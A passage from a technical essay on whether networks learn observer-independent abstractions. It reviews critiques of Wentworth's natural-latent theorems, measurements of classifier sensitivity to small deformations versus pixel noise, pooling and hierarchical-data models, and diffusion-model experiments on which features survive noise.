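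They also object that the theorems establish much less than readers tend to assume. Wentworth had written that the existence of low-dimensional summaries at a distance was more or less proven, though he noted that their dimension still had to be addressed. They reply that the low dimension is exactly what needed to be proven. The Telephone Theorem also holds for a chain that copies every detail perfectly, in which case the "summary" is the entire message.

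Many of the results also apply only at infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy, so an infinite limit discards it. The same happens to the magnetisation pattern of the critical Ising cylinder, whose correlation falls to 0.0004 across a buffer ten times as long as the circumference and to zero in the limit. Taken literally, the Telephone Theorem would leave no summary, though the magnetisation is the right macro-variable at every finite distance. The magnetisation stands out because it fades more slowly than the alternatives, but the theorem does not rank variables by how fast they fade.

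Nate Soares, another AI-safety researcher, questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics and reached a similar verdict. He wanted a theory that would explain concepts such as "window", but the main theorem about resampling worked only with infinitely many variables, and the world has finitely many windows. Wentworth hoped another theorem would show that abstractions have a simple statistical form, but Soares pointed out that it assumes a small summary of the data already exists, which was what Soares wanted explained. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap, and later admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

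Wentworth and Lorell's theorem answers part of this criticism because it applies to finite systems and has explicit error bounds. But it doesn't show that natural latents are common or small, and its examples are calculations and informal arguments rather than measurements on trained networks.

The theory also doesn't specify how to divide a system into parts, which Chan, Lang and Jenner consider a serious weakness of every version. Suppose the positions of two particles are Gaussian with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, so that they share 1.2 bits. We can also describe the particles by their midpoint and the signed distance between them. These two quantities are independent, so they share no information, even though the particles haven't changed. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have already agreed on the parts. That is reasonable for chunks of gas, but a layer's activations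 can be described neuron by neuron or along any other set of axes, and the theory gives no basis for choosing one.

### Goals, and the difference between bits and importance

The best case for abstractions that do not depend on the observer comes from the example of a gas, and Soares finds it appealing despite his criticisms. Someone who knows the gas's energy can give the correct probability of each velocity that a particular molecule might have a long time from now. Even a far more intelligent observer can't improve on this prediction by learning more about the starting state, unless they learn it in almost perfect detail.

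Soares doubts that everyday concepts are like this. He expects a definition loose enough to include windows to also include a vast number of other variables, and he thinks a mind's design, training and aims will largely determine which of them it uses. Wentworth holds that goals affect which abstractions a mind picks, while the environment determines which ones are available. He compares this to choosing books from a shelf that someone else has stocked.

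The comparison requires the information to be divided into separate variables, like separate books, but Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that no theorem provides this division. We can determine both a gear's temperature and its speed from any patch of it, so we can also determine any weighted sum of the two. As with equally correlated modes in the Gaussian bottleneck, there is no mathematical reason to prefer one combination over another.

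Mutual information also measures the quantity of information without regard to its importance. If a building has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching fire on a given day, learning whether it is on fire provides 0.011 bits on average. Learning the result of a coin toss announced over the building's loudspeakers provides 1 bit. In the earlier coin example, Wentworth and Lorell's bound allowed an error of 0.12 bits. With that tolerance, the guarantee would still hold if Bob's latent omitted the fire. A researcher could give the fire more weight, but that would require a judgement about what matters, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

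### Information that no single part contains

The redundancy requirement also rules out many ordinary concepts. "Dog" is not a natural latent over atoms, because a single atom carries practically no information about whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. That information is in the arrangement of many atoms. Using larger parts instead of atoms sometimes helps, since a strand of DNA or a patch of face may be enough to identify the animal. It would not help with a precisely engineered machine in which the position of each component is compatible with several states of the whole.

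Wentworth accepts that requiring every part to reveal the variable is too strict for everyday concepts. A looser condition requires only that the variable survive the loss of any one part, but he considers this too weak, because a dog remains recognisable after losing far more than one atom. He would prefer a condition in between, under which most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the variable. However, one can spread information about a variable over many parts so that any 2% of them reveal it while any smaller group reveals nothing. Such a variable would pass the test without resembling a shared property like temperature.

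He suggested that a limit on the size of each variable might exclude these cases, because he believed they require variables with enormous entropy. But Shamir's secret sharing, a cryptographic method, produces such cases with smaller variables. A dealer splits a secret into many shares so that any chosen number of them recover it and any fewer reveal nothing. Each share can be as short as the secret, provided the secret has enough bits to give every share its own number. The condition would therefore need more than a size limit to exclude such codes.

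## Image classifiers under pixel noise and small displacements

The theorems about natural latents do not show which variables a trained network will compute. This is easier to measure in image classifiers, because researchers can randomly change the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, or shift parts of it slightly without changing what it shows, and compare the effects on the network's output. Training affects the two sensitivities differently. Among the networks that researchers have compared most closely, the better classifiers were less sensitive to displacement relative to noise, but more sensitive to the noise itself.

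### Stability under small deformations

Two people rarely write a 7 in exactly the same shape, so their images differ at many pixels although the digit is the same. Bruna and Mallat (2012) proposed in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* that a representation for classifying images should change little under small, smooth deformations. They did not want complete invariance, because a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7. Their condition instead limits how far the representation can move:

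‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C ‖x‖ max |∇τ|.

Here Φ(x) is the representation of image x, and x_τ is the image after a deformation that moves the point u by τ(u). The gradient ∇τ measures how much the displacement differs between neighbouring points, and C is a constant. Halving the deformation halves the limit. If every point shifts by the same amount, the gradient is zero, so the representation must not change.

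One common way to ignore position is to treat the image as a sum of waves and record each wave's strength but not its position, which fails this condition. Stretching the picture by 1% turns a wave with 200 cycles across the frame into one with about 198, which counts as an entirely different wave. The same stretch barely affects a wave with two cycles. Bruna and Mallat therefore used *wavelets*, short waves that cover a small region and respond to a band of frequencies, so a slight stretch changes their response only slightly. Their network computes the wavelet responses, takes absolute values and averages them over a neighbourhood. It then applies wavelets to the absolute values to recover some of the detail that the averaging removes. Although all the filters were fixed in advance and only the final classifier was trained, the network achieved state-of-the-art results for its time on handwritten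 digits and textures.

Mallat (2016) argues in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* that small deformations constrain a classifier much more than shifts do. Two numbers describe any shift of an image, whereas a deformation can move every region differently. A classifier that tolerates deformations can therefore disregard many more differences between images. He adds that nobody knows in advance how large a deformation can be and still be harmless, since a deformation that preserves one digit may change another.

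Bruna and Mallat designed their network to have this stability. Early evidence cast doubt on whether ordinary networks acquire it through training. Several experiments found that shifting an image slightly could change a trained network's output a lot, though some of them cropped the image or made it look unlike the training data.

### Two perturbations of equal size

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of perturbation in one experiment, which they describe in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. A *diffeomorphism* is a smooth deformation that one can smoothly undo. To generate typical ones, they drew a random displacement for every point (u, v) of the image, where u and v run from 0 to 1. The horizontal part is

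τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

and the vertical part has the same form with fresh random numbers. Each coefficient C_ij comes from a bell curve with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The sines vanish at the edges, so the frame of the picture stays in place. T sets the size of the deformation. A cutoff c limits its detail by keeping only the terms with i² + j² ≤ c². Among all distributions with the same average squared gradient, this one is the most random, so it does not favour any particular kind of distortion.

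The main comparison uses c = 3, which leaves four waves in each direction. Pixels move by about one pixel, which requires T ≈ 0.002 for a 32 × 32 image. If the displacement is much smaller than a pixel, the result depends on how the software fills in values between pixels. If the displacement is too large, the picture folds over itself or breaks into pieces.

The noise must change the image by as much as the deformation does, so Petrini and colleagues measured the typical distance between an image and its deformed version (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) and used random noise of that length. Suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 picture is black (0) and the right half is white (1). Moving the edge sideways by one pixel keeps it sharp and changes 32 pixels by 1 each, a distance of √32 ≈ 5.7. Noise of the same length changes all 1,024 pixels by about 0.18 each, which covers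 the whole picture in faint grain.

Let f(x) be the network's output for image x, τx the deformed image and η the noise. Petrini and colleagues define

D_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

G_f = ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x) − f(z)‖²⟩,

R_f = D_f / G_f.

The angle brackets stand for a typical value, usually the median, over test images and random perturbations, and z is another test image. D_f is the sensitivity to displacement, G_f is the sensitivity to noise, and lower values mean greater stability. If D_f is 0.01, displacing the image moves the output a tenth as far as replacing it with another image. Dividing by the variation between images prevents a network from looking sensitive just because its outputs are large, much as the cap on variance did for the learned variables of the critical magnets. This variation cancels in the ratio R_f.

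### What training changes

Before training, R_f was close to 1 on all four image collections, so the networks were about as sensitive to displacement as to noise. After training, strong architectures had an R_f of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. These were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. An R_f of 0.01 means that displacement moves the output a tenth as far as equally large noise does.

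Weaker architectures did not show this change. In a *fully connected* network, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, R_f started near 1 and rose during training. LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, reached about 0.6 on one collection and stayed above 1 on the others. In the strong networks, relative stability increased layer by layer, and R_f began to fall only once the training set exceeded about 1,000 images. For the ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks, it then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training images over part of the range.

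The researchers had trained most of these networks on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, which could have taught them to tolerate displacement. Training without such copies, or with smoothly deformed copies, changed R_f only slightly.

Petrini and colleagues then compared 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The error on new images, ε, closely followed the formula

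ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

This implies that the error falls by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold decrease in R_f, for example from about 6.3% at R_f = 0.1 to 2% at R_f = 0.01. The correlation between the logarithms of the error ε and R_f was 0.97, much stronger than the link between error and depth. Pretraining a network on a larger dataset lowered both its error and its R_f.

The formula does not show that lowering R_f improves classification, because the architectures range from simple early designs to the best of the time and differ in many ways that could affect both R_f and classification error. Petrini and colleagues conjecture that a given R_f might set a lower limit on the error for a particular dataset.

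### The better classifiers are less robust to noise

The separate correlations are stronger evidence against the simple noise test. A positive number in the table means that networks with higher values of the measure make more errors.

| Image collection | D_f (displacement) | G_f (noise) | R_f (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
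| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

Every correlation with G_f is negative, so the networks that noise disturbs more tend to classify better. Ranking the CIFAR-10 networks by their robustness to noise would put many of the worst classifiers near the top. Displacement is a better criterion, but on CIFAR-10 it accounts for only about 38% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, compared with 94% for the ratio. The ratio's advantage is small on the handwritten digits and on Tiny ImageNet, and on the house numbers D_f alone does better.

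Adding training data had a similar effect. G_f rose with training set size in every case Petrini and colleagues tested, but D_f rose for some combinations of network and data and fell for others. Training does not reliably make networks more stable under displacement in absolute terms, which is why the earlier experiments seemed to contradict the hypothesis.

The pattern might have arisen because the training images were clean, so nothing in training discouraged sensitivity to noise. Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) checked this in *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* by adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images. Error still rose with D_f and R_f and fell with G_f.

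G_f measures how far the network's outputs move, not how often its answer changes. Noise can shift the scores for all ten classes without changing which class scores highest. A high G_f therefore means that the scores are not a stable output in the sense defined earlier, but the correct class may still be recoverable from the noisy image. The perturbations here are random, not adversarial.

### The stripe model

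Petrini and colleagues explain the result with a simple classification problem. Each data point is a list of numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and its label depends on only one of them, the informative coordinate. The labels alternate in stripes along this coordinate. The other coordinates stand in for displacement, because moving a point along them never changes its correct label.

Suppose two points with opposite labels differ by 0.1 along the informative coordinate and by 5 in the irrelevant ones, and a network must output −1 for one point and +1 for the other. A network that uses all the coordinates can spread the change in output over the full distance of about 5, with a slope of 0.4. A network that uses only the informative coordinate has to make the whole change within 0.1, so its slope is 20. Noise that moves a point by 0.01 along the informative coordinate changes the first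 network's output by almost nothing and the second network's by 0.2.

The steep slope also improves classification. A network that ignores the irrelevant coordinates has the same steep slope everywhere along the boundary, even where there are no training points. Two nearby examples with opposite labels are therefore enough for it to learn where the boundary lies for all values of the irrelevant coordinates. On this account, good classifiers are sensitive to noise because they have learned exactly where the correct label changes.

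The model may also explain why R_f falls with more data. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of 30 coordinates, only one of which is informative. Before training, all the weights have a similar size and R_f is about 1. Suppose that after some training the informative weight is 1 and each of the others is 0.1. Noise in the 29 irrelevant coordinates then adds variance proportional to 0.1² to the sum, while the same total noise spread over all 30 coordinates adds variance proportional to (1 + 29 × 0.1²)/30, so their ratio, R_f, is about 0.23. The irrelevant weights come from chance patterns in the training sample, so they shrink as one over the square root of the number of training examples. With ten times as many examples, R_f falls to about 0.029.

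In the stripe model, the irrelevant directions are the same for every point, but in real images, the pixel changes that amount to a small shift depend on the picture. Fully connected networks can learn to ignore fixed directions, as the model's network does, but they did not become relatively stable on images. The model explains why relative stability and noise sensitivity can rise together, but not how a convolutional network achieves this.

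### How pooling adds up noise

Tomasini and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the networks. Each *channel* of a convolutional layer has its own set of filters and produces one map of responses. *Spatial pooling* adds or averages responses at neighbouring positions, so that their exact location no longer matters. *Channel pooling* combines channels whose filters are transformed versions of one another. For example, if one channel responds to upright edges and another to tilted edges, the sum of their responses stays the same when an upright edge tilts.

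A network can learn spatial pooling without a layer designed for it by making all the weights in a filter nearly equal. Training VGG11, an 11-layer network, on CIFAR-10 made the filters in layers 2 to 6 much more uniform. To separate spatial pooling from channel pooling, Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels between layers but left each filter unchanged, which disrupts only channel pooling. The relative sensitivity still fell with depth, though less than before, so the networks use both kinds of pooling.

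They then designed tasks that spatial pooling alone can solve. In one task, each image contains two bright pixels on an empty background, and the network must determine whether both lie in the same block. In the one-dimensional version, the image is a row of pixels. Each layer sums each group of neighbouring values, so the sums in deeper layers count the bright pixels in larger and larger blocks.

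If a bright pixel moves one place left or right with equal probability, the block totals change only when it crosses the edge of a block, which happens with probability 1/A for a block of A pixels. Pooling over larger blocks therefore makes the representation less sensitive to displacement.

Noise behaves differently because of the *rectifier*, which sets negative values to zero at each layer. If noise values are equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel when summed over a block, and the square of the sum grows in proportion to A. Because larger blocks are fewer, the total squared noise across the layer stays constant. But in an empty part of the image, the rectifier removes the negative noise and keeps the positive, which can't cancel. The sum then grows in proportion to A and its square in proportion to A², so the total across the layer grows roughly in proportion to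 A. The table assumes Gaussian noise and gives the total relative to the noise at the input.

| Pixels in a block | Chance that a one-pixel move changes the totals | Squared noise without a rectifier | Squared noise with a rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 1/64 | 1 | 10.5 |

D falls as 1/A and G rises as A, so D/G falls as 1/A². For layers whose groups overlap, Tomasini and colleagues derive a faster fall in D, so D/G falls as 1/A³. Small networks trained on the tasks broadly followed both predictions, and their filters became almost uniform. In one network, the average first-layer filter changed from (0.013, 0.002, −0.007) to (0.29, 0.26, 0.29). For the network with overlapping groups, Tomasini and colleagues made the test easier by rectifying the noise before adding it to the image, because with ordinary noise the network's 12 layers were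 too few to show the predicted growth.

Pooling resembles computing block spins in the Ising magnet, where summing made the variable more robust to noise because the spins in a block tend to agree. In the two-pixel images, however, a block's pixels have no common signal for the sum to reinforce, and rectified noise does not cancel. Whether coarse-graining by averaging protects against noise therefore depends on both the system and the operation applied before averaging.

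Much of the added noise is also predictable. For a block of 64 pixels with noise of variance 1, the rectified noise sums to about 25.5, and this total varies by about 4.7 from one sample to the next. An observer who knew the noise variance could subtract the 25.5. Because the noise moves the representation mostly in a known direction, the size of the movement overstates how much information about the bright pixels is lost. The noise test can therefore reject a variable that an observer could still read after the subtraction.

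The pooling calculation and the stripe model explain different parts of the result. The calculation traces noise through the layers and depends on the rectifier, while the stripe model's argument about steep slopes would also apply to networks without one. For real photographs, where channel pooling also contributes, nobody has measured the two effects separately.

### Why labels tolerate displacement

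These explanations assume that small displacements do not change the label. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) derives this property from the structure of the data. The paper starts from the observation that a few lines are enough to draw a dog, and that the drawing still shows a dog if those lines move slightly. If the informative features are sparse, the empty space between them lets them move slightly without changing the label.

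Their Sparse Random Hierarchy Model turns this into a set of rules for producing artificial data. A class label produces a short string of high-level features, each feature produces a string of lower-level features, and so on down to the input symbols. Each feature has several alternative strings, called synonyms, one of which is chosen at random. No two features share a string. Every informative symbol also comes with a fixed number of blanks and can take any position among them.

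With three levels, eight classes, eight possible symbols at each level, two symbols per string, eight synonyms per feature and one blank per symbol, an input has 64 positions, eight of which hold informative symbols. Each class has about 2.1 million combinations of synonyms and 16,384 arrangements of symbol positions, so it has about 34 billion possible inputs.

Even so, a deep network needs few examples. For convolutional networks, Tomasini and Wyart found that the number required is

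P* ≈ C (s₀ + 1)² n m^L,

where s₀ is the number of blanks per symbol, n is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms, L is the number of levels and C is a constant. In the example this comes to 16,384 times C. If the network has to learn separate filters for each position, the factor (s₀ + 1)² becomes (s₀ + 1)^L, because each filter then sees blanks most of the time. They can justify the exponent L but not the exponent 2, which so far rests on experiments.

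Tomasini and Wyart tested what the networks had learned by replacing low-level strings with their synonyms in some tests and moving symbols among their blanks in others. The internal representation became insensitive to both changes at about the same number of training examples, which was also when the error dropped. This held for several kinds of network, including fully connected ones. The two insensitivities emerge together because all versions of a feature, whatever their wording or position, have the same correlation with the class label. Once the training set is large enough to distinguish this correlation from chance, the network can group them together. Low sensitivity to displacement is then a sign that the network has found the hidden features, which would explain its correlation with performance.

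The hidden features are natural macro-variables in this model, because they determine the class and leave out the details of wording and position. Random noise would be a poor way to find them. In the example, replacing one of the eight informative symbols with a random different one changes the class about 70% of the time, averaged over possible sets of rules, while replacing all of the lowest-level strings with synonyms never changes the class, even though it can alter all eight symbols. The effect on the class depends on whether a change respects the rules that generated the data, which the number of altered symbols does not reliably indicate.

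The insensitivity to displacement follows from how Tomasini and Wyart placed the blanks, so the model is not evidence that photographs have the same structure. It also doesn't explain the rise in G_f, since their experiments measure displacement and synonyms but not noise. They could not test the synonym prediction on real photographs because they had no way to replace parts of a picture with equivalent ones, though they suggest that noise-based image generators might make this possible.

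### Vision transformers and language

The 2021 figures describe convolutional and fully connected networks from before *vision transformers* became common. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others, so a feature does not have to pass through successive rounds of local pooling. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that these models retain detailed image information in all their layers, while convolutional networks discard it. If so, the formula ε ≈ 0.2 √R_f and the pooling explanation may not apply to vision transformers.

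Recent experiments measure related properties but do not compare noise with a small deformation of equal size. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how much a model's representation changes under ordinary image changes of varying strength, such as compression, brightness and Gaussian noise. Vision transformers, the newer architecture, were generally more robust than ResNets, whereas the newer CIFAR-10 networks tended to be less robust to noise. This does not refute the earlier result, because the models differ in other respects and the experiment measures representations instead of final outputs.

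*What DINO saw* (2026) tests how moving the whole image affects the features of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. A simple classifier trained on these features marks which object each part of a photograph belongs to, and the score measures the overlap between the marked and true regions. Shifting the image sideways, with the part that left the frame reappearing on the other side, barely changed the score, from 0.762 to 0.760. Turning the image upside down reduced the score to 0.476, and rotating the image by 90 degrees reduced it to 0.456. The experiment reverses each movement in the features before classifying them, so the stable score after the sideways shift shows that the features move with the image, not that they stay the same.

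Other work shows why a stable output is weak evidence about a model's internal variables. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests a model that answers questions about images and finds that changes which preserve an image's meaning can reverse the model's answers. It also examines cases where the answer stays the same, since the internal representation may still have changed. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generates different images that produce the same response in a chosen output unit. For a vision transformer, images made by varying the pixels directly were much harder for people to interpret than those made by varying deeper representations. A unit can evidently be invariant to changes that don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

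A high signal-to-noise ratio is also not enough to make image classes easy to read from a layer's activations. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compares how much a layer's activations vary between images with how much they vary under added noise. In the late layers of some models, the differences between images were large relative to the noise, yet a simple linear classifier could not accurately identify the images' classes from the activations.

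For language, Tomasini and Wyart propose measuring how stable a model's response is when real synonyms replace words in a text, and whether that stability correlates with its performance. Displacement is harder to apply to text, because moving one word by one place can change a sentence's meaning, as when "only Anna ate fish" becomes "Anna only ate fish", whereas moving every part of a photograph by a pixel doesn't change its subject.

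## Diffusion models: which features survive at each noise level

The experiments on image classifiers measured how far noise moves a network's output. A network trained to remove noise can instead show what an observer could still recover from the noisy image, at every noise level from faint grain to pure static.

### Learning to repair damaged inputs

An *autoencoder* is a network that turns an input into a representation and then reconstructs the input from it. If the representation is large enough, the network can copy the input and learn nothing about its structure. In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) prevented this by setting a random share of the input's values to zero and training the network to reconstruct the original from what was left. With a share of 25%, a 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit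 loses 196 of its 784 values.

Vincent and colleagues reasoned that the stable structure in an image shows up in many pixels, so a network should be able to recover it when some of them are missing. This is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents. A network can fill in a gap in a pen stroke from the pixels around it, but it can't restore a pixel that is independent of all the others. They used the representations learned from damaged inputs as a starting point for training classifiers, and report a clear advantage over ordinary autoencoders on a set of digit-recognition tasks, some with rotated digits or cluttered backgrounds.

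However, minimising the reconstruction error maximises a lower bound on the information that the representation contains about the whole input, not only about what matters for recognising digits. If the digit is printed over a photograph, the network has to reconstruct the photograph too.

### Noise level as a scale

A *diffusion model* extends the idea to a whole range of noise levels. It mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise η to give

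x_t = √ᾱ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) η,

where ᾱ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (pure noise) as the step t runs from 0 to T. A network learns to undo this a little at a time. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, usually adding a small amount of fresh noise at each step. Many clean images are compatible with a very noisy one, and a perfect model would pick among them at random with the correct probabilities.

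Noise level can act as a scale because photographs vary much more in their slow changes, such as from bright sky to dark ground, than in their fine texture. In natural images, a wave's variance falls roughly as the square of its frequency. A wave with 2 cycles across the picture therefore has about 100 times the variance of one with 20 cycles, and masking it takes about 100 times as much noise variance. Independent noise on every pixel adds the same variance to every wave, so increasing it masks the texture first and the overall composition last. Equal noise produced the same ranking by variance in the Gaussian bottleneck. The ranking comes from the data, since the noise would mask all the waves together if they had the same variance.

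Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Information Dynamics in Diffusion*, measured the order directly. They compared the errors of two denoisers, one of which also receives a feature Y of the clean image. Let γ = ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) be the signal-to-noise ratio and X_γ the noisy image, scaled so that its noise has variance 1. For the best possible denoisers,

dI(Y; X_γ)/dγ = ½ [error without Y − error with Y],

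where the errors are average squared errors and the information is in units of 1.44 bits. Adding up the right-hand side from pure noise to a given γ gives the information about Y that is still recoverable at that level. On CIFAR-10, the small photographs used in the classifier experiments, low frequencies became recoverable at heavy noise and higher ones only as the noise decreased. The frequency bands share information, so Pan and colleagues counted only what each band adds to the coarser ones.

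### Noising an image and denoising it again

In a forward-backward experiment, researchers add noise to an image up to some step t, denoise it with a diffusion model, and compare the result with the original. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) did this in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of the dataset's 1,000 classes, at a resolution of 256 × 256. The diffusion model had T = 1,000 steps and did not receive the class as an input, so its only information about the original class came from the noisy image.

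To compare the images, they passed both through ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier whose top five predictions include the right class 96.9% of the time. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity of the two sets of activations, which is 1 for activations that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Early layers respond mostly to local features such as edges and colours, and the last layer outputs the class scores.

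With little noise, the early layers changed first and the class stayed the same. At about t = T/2, the class scores' similarity to the original dropped sharply, while the early layers' similarity kept falling smoothly. The order of the layers then reversed, and the early layers became the most similar to the original. In the generated pictures, for example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and at another noise level it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights. Three ResNet classifiers gave the same pattern as ConvNeXt.

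Ho and colleagues, who introduced the experiment in 2020, observed that light noise changes only fine details and that only large-scale features remain after heavy noise. Sclocchi and colleagues agree about light noise but not about heavy noise.

The disagreement is partly about what "large-scale" means. The colour of a big patch is a low-level feature for a classifier, but it also has a long wavelength, so noise removes it late. Some of the similarity in the early layers may come from surviving patches of colour and brightness. That would fit the butterfly better than it fits the wolf's ears. Either way, the class, which is the most abstract variable, did not last longest.

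### Why the class disappears abruptly

To explain the threshold, Sclocchi and colleagues used the Random Hierarchy Model, which works like Tomasini and Wyart's model without the blanks. It has L levels, with v possible symbols at each level, s symbols per string and m synonymous strings per feature. The rules therefore permit a share f = m/v^(s−1) of all possible strings. In the main example, v = 32, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 10, so an input has 1,024 symbols and the rules permit one string in four.

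Because the model is a tree, an algorithm called belief propagation can compute the ideal denoiser exactly. It passes probabilities up from the symbols to the class and back down again. Suppose that the noise leaves an observer with a probability p for each original symbol and spreads the rest evenly over the other 31. One level up, the average probability of the correct feature is approximately

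p′ = [pˢ + a(1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f(1 − pˢ)].

The denominator covers the correct string and all the wrong strings that the rules permit. The number a, about 0.007 here, is the chance that a wrong string is a synonym of the correct one.

Repeating this step takes the observer up the tree, and the outcome depends on whether the symbols start above or below p = 0.29. From 35%, the probability rises to 38%, 42% and 47% over the first three levels and reaches 97% at the class. From 25%, it falls to 23%, 21% and 18%, and ends at 3%, which is chance for 32 classes. The probability that an input symbol survives denoising also depends on information from its neighbours. The values below follow from the paper's average-case formulas.

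| Probability of each original symbol from its own noisy reading | Class survives | Input symbol survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 35% | 97% | 92% |
| 25% | 3% | 54% |
| 10% | 3% | 13% |

Between the second and third rows, the class goes from almost certain to completely lost, while more than half of the symbols survive. An observer has a noisy reading of each symbol, which at 25% still favours the correct symbol ten to one over any particular alternative, but has to infer the class from these readings through ten levels of rules. Once the probability is below the threshold, each level adds to the uncertainty.

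Above the threshold, the class is more robust than the symbols because the rules allow errors to be corrected. A string with one wrong symbol is permitted only with probability f, and otherwise the observer can detect the error. Each level therefore multiplies a small error rate by about sf, which is ½ in this example. If sf is greater than 1, the error rate grows at each level, and in a deep tree any amount of noise destroys the class. This is why the class was fragile in Tomasini and Wyart's example, where the rules permitted every string and f was therefore 1.

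The class in this model is the kind of macro-variable a noise test should find, but whether it passes depends on how redundant the rules are and how much noise the researcher adds. One way to apply Greenspan and colleagues' proposal is to rank features by the most noise they survive, which would put individual symbols ahead of the class.

Two further experiments test whether the hierarchy is responsible for the pattern in the photographs. A convolutional network trained on data from the hierarchical model reached 99.2% accuracy, and its layers showed the same reversal. Sclocchi and colleagues then tried data without a hierarchy, two Gaussian clouds of points in 1,024 dimensions. The class again changed at a characteristic noise level, but all the classifier's layers changed along with it and their order did not reverse. An abrupt loss of the class is therefore weak evidence of a hierarchy.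 The reversal is better evidence, but it does not prove that photographs follow tree-like rules, since other kinds of structure might produce it too.

### Changes that come in blocks

If a high-level feature changes, all the symbols below it tend to change together. In a follow-up, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, used this to look for hidden features without a classifier. They recorded which symbols changed in each forward-backward run and computed the covariance C_ij between changes at positions i and j. The *susceptibility*,

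χ = Σ_ij C_ij / Σ_i C_ii,

measures the size of the blocks that change together. It is 1 if the symbols change independently and 8 if they change in separate blocks of eight.

In the hierarchical model, the theory predicts that blocks grow without limit as the noise approaches the class threshold from either side. Simulations with nine levels were consistent with this. Block size peaked where the probability of each symbol, based on its own reading, was about 28%, close to the 29% from the formula above.

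For text, the researchers used a diffusion model that hides words and then fills them in, instead of adding Gaussian noise. They tested it on 300 Wikipedia passages of 128 *tokens* each (a token is a word or part of a word). When few tokens were hidden, isolated words changed. Changes were correlated over the longest distance, seven to eight tokens, when about 60% of the tokens were hidden, and over shorter distances when more were hidden. For photographs, the researchers divided each picture into 7 × 7 patches and compared the patches' representations in CLIP, a vision transformer. The susceptibility peaked at 60–70% of the full noising process, around the point where the class changed.

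Nearby pixels in a photograph are correlated, which might produce blocks of changes even without a hierarchy. To check this, Sclocchi and colleagues ran the same procedure on random Gaussian fields with long-range correlations. The blocks grew steadily as the noise increased, up to pure noise, with no peak at an intermediate level.

The peak for text is evidence of structure beyond simple correlation, but the length reaches only seven or eight tokens, while the theory predicts unlimited growth. Nobody identified the features that changed, either. The image result is complicated by the fact that CLIP's patches exchange information, so a change of class could alter many patch representations at once even where the picture itself changed little.

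### Many small steps instead of one large one

The features that survive one large dose of noise can differ from those that survive many small doses. In *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026) repeatedly noised and denoised the same item and tracked how long each level of the hierarchy stayed correlated with its starting value. The smallest possible step hides one symbol and redraws it given all the others, which is the procedure Wentworth had used to define abstractions.

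In the Random Hierarchy Model, such small steps can leave the chain trapped. If the rules permit only a small share of strings, most single changes break a rule, and the valid inputs split into groups that small steps can't connect. By the paper's estimate, this happens in a deep tree when the rules permit less than about 40% of two-symbol strings. A trapped chain's state always depends partly on where it started, and its low-level features change faster than its high-level ones. Hiding more symbols at each step lets the chain escape, and with large enough steps the high-level features change faster.

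Kang and colleagues found the same reversal in text. They applied a diffusion language model to 256 passages of 128 tokens and measured how the activations of a second language model, Mistral 7B, changed. When each step hid the smallest share of tokens, all layers changed slowly, and among the early and middle layers the deeper ones retained more of the original text. When each step hid a large share, the deeper layers changed faster. The text degenerated after about 300 hidden tokens in total, or just over two per position, so the chains of steps had to be short. The experiment can therefore show that layers change slowly under small steps, but not that they retain the original text permanently.

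The number of variables redrawn at once can reverse which features appear stable, so it matters even more than Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection to single redraws implied.

### Adding the noise somewhere else

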